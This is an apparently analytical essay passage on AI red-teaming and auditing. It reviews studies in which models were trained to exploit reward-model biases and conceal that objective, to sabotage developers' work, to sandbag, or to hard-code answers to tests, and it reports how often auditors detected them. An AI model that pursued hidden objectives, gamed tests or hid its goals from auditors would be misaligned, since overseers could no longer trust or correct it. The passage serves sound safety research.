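*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) found no consensus on what red-teaming should cover, how to structure it or how to assess the results. It warned that using red-teaming to answer every regulatory concern "verges on security theater". *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) adds that many testers concentrate on the model and neglect the product around it. This criticism applies less to Microsoft's team, which attacks whole products, including their databases and input filters.

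The instructions that testers receive also limit what they find. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods, then had one AI attacker follow 45 versions of the instructions against five models. Changing the kind of harm named in the instructions shifted the attacker's odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with about 1.31 for changing the model under test. When a red team reports little harm, that result may therefore depend almost as much on the instructions as on the model.

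Feffer and colleagues conclude that coverage is a design decision and point out that rewriting instructions takes almost no effort. A HAZOP worksheet could help with the rewriting, but how the red team uses it might matter. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions contained examples (21.7%, against 14.4% without them) and less often when they contained definitions of harm (15.1%, against 18.7% without them). A worksheet row is closer to a definition than to an example, so adding an example may help. The evidence for this is weak because the examples and definitions came with five existing templates that also differed in other ways.

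Success rates are hard to compare across exercises. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that researchers often compare rates that measure different things. The 2026 contest's rate depends on which attempts are counted, since its 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of those that participants submitted for judging. The number of tries also matters. If each try has an independent 2% chance of success, at least one of 50 will succeed 64% of the time.

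This criticism applies to rankings and trends but not to finding a fault, because one reproducible failure shows that a model can fail in that way. Bullwinkel and colleagues similarly distinguish red-teaming from benchmarking. Guidewords are not obviously more consistent, given how much the analysts' results varied across Guiochet's three robot projects.

### A model trained to exploit its reward model

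In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues planted a fault in a model and asked four teams of people to find it. The model's objective was to do whatever reward models favour, including things that people do not want. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe the three stages of its training:

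1. The model learned from artificial documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for answers that end with film recommendations.
2. The researchers used example answers and reinforcement learning to make the model act on these biases, but left some of the biases out.
3. They trained the model not to reveal its objective.

The biases omitted from the second stage of training show whether the model has learned a general objective or only specific habits. In the replication, which used a Llama model and DPO, the model also exploited omitted biases, apparently because it had connected what it read about reward models with what training rewarded.

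*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. This is encouraging, although four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports on a later game at UK AISI that included harmless models as decoys. The auditors in that game classified one of five models correctly, then two of five with more access.

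Questioning the model revealed little. Marks and colleagues tried two ways of getting it to write outside its role as an assistant, which brought out information about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples. Even at the lower rate, an auditor who took 100 samples would have a 70% chance of seeing something relevant, but would still have to recognise it. In the replication, both rates were close to zero. An automated red-teamer also almost never got the model to admit to the biases, even when it already knew what they were.

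The habits themselves were easier to see. The replicated model recommended films after explaining photosynthesis and gave the number of days in July as 31.0. But a red-teamer told to make the model behave badly would have little reason to report an unwanted film recommendation, since each habit is nearly harmless and the serious problem is the objective behind them.

An auditor who notices the film recommendations and has access to the training data can search it for them and find documents that explain the habit as a bias of reward models. From those documents, the auditor can find the other biases, which could connect the film recommendations to the decimal places and suggest what the model's hidden objective may be. Without the data, the auditor would have to guess how the two habits are related.

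Anthropic's later experiments, in which AI agents repeated the audit, support this. Tools for searching the training data by meaning and for examining the model's internal activity were key to the agents' success. The result probably overstates how much data access would help in an ordinary investigation, because developers' data will rarely contain documents that explain the fault. If a filter had removed every split vote, for example, a search of the remaining labels would not find them, and an auditor would need records of how the developers built the dataset.

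### Audits by AI agents

Unlike human teams, AI agents can repeat an audit many times without remembering the answer. The table covers Anthropic's study and two later ones. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built AuditBench by training 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested five versions of Claude, three of which they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work.

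| What the auditors had to find | Auditor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The hidden objective | One agent | Succeeded in 13% of runs |
| The hidden objective | Many agents, with their findings combined | Succeeded in 42% of runs |
| Ten implanted behaviours | A red-teaming agent | Found seven |
| One behaviour in each AuditBench model | An agent that could only chat | Succeeded in 35.5% of runs |
| One behaviour in each AuditBench model | An agent with the best additional tool | Succeeded in 58.0% of runs |
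| Three saboteurs among five models | An agent alone | Exposed one saboteur |
| Three saboteurs among five models | A person working with an agent | Classified all five correctly |

The AuditBench scores are fairly generous, since an agent could make ten guesses and needed only one to be right. Even so, agents averaged 22.2% across tools on the hardest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from example conversations. They averaged 51.3% on the easiest group, which had learned from documents describing the behaviour. The researchers also used different methods to train the two groups not to confess, so the type of training data may not explain the whole gap.

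Many of the agents' failures occurred because they did not think of the right explanation. One AuditBench model wrote programs that returned the answers to known test cases without solving the problem. A tool for examining the model's internal activity pointed towards programming contests, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A worksheet row on programs that merely pass their tests would have given them the right explanation to consider.

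A list of ideas can also distract an auditor. Anthropic's Petri, an automated tester, simulates situations from short instructions and scores the resulting conversations. Agents that received Petri's summaries recognised models that deferred to users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for agents that could only chat. But they recognised models with a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 for the chat-only agents. Agents that read the summaries questioned the models about a third as often, and many of their questions were about Petri's suggestions. A HAZOP worksheet could narrow an audit in the same way.

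People still played an important part in the sabotage audit. Petri produced about 2,100 conversations, and many individual summaries correctly identified sabotage. The overall report lost this evidence for two of the three saboteurs because all five models misbehaved in various ways. A researcher who read the highest-scoring conversations sorted the models correctly within two hours. The task was easier than the hidden-objective audit in one respect, because Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

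A model can recognise a test when the simulated situation looks artificial. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that in audits for reward hacking, giving the auditor real system prompts, tools and code raised a measure of realism from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate of hacking did not change significantly, which is mildly reassuring about the earlier audits.

### What each method would miss

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of HAZOP and red-teaming on the same training pipeline. The hidden-objective audit is only a partial substitute, because its designers introduced the fault deliberately, and a HAZOP team with their plans could have read the answer there. The comparison is fairer if we imagine that a developer had collected the documents about reward models by accident, and that the reward model really had most of the biases the documents described.

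The worksheet would miss the documents because its first stage begins with a model that can already predict text, and none of its 16 parameters covers the text that model was trained on. If the team added such a parameter, the guideword AS WELL AS could reasonably prompt them to ask whether that text included descriptions of the reward model. Asking this takes little effort before training, when the developer can still remove the documents. After training, the developer might have to start again from an earlier version of the model.

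The team could also find many of the biases by applying AS WELL AS to the features that raise the score and testing the reward model for each one. This would miss biases that the policy had read about but the reward model did not have. More importantly, the team would probably list film recommendations and needless decimal places in the consequence column. It would need unusual foresight to write that the policy would start looking for other ways to raise its reward model score.

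Red-teamers, by contrast, could observe the habits in the trained model, including ones the reward never encouraged, but might treat them as unrelated quirks. The developers could then train away each habit without removing the hidden objective. To find the common cause, the red-teamers would need the training data, some view of the model's internal activity, or a very good guess.

Ganguli and colleagues suggested combining a taxonomy of attacks with open-ended probing, and a worksheet could serve as the taxonomy. Each row that identifies a hazard could become an instruction for Petri, whose standard instructions in the AuditBench study covered a fairly narrow range of scenarios, many about high-stakes sabotage. When testers notice an odd habit in the model, they could use the worksheet to decide which data, labels or reward signals to inspect. Developers should probably keep the worksheet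 from some testers, so that they are more likely to find hazards it omits.
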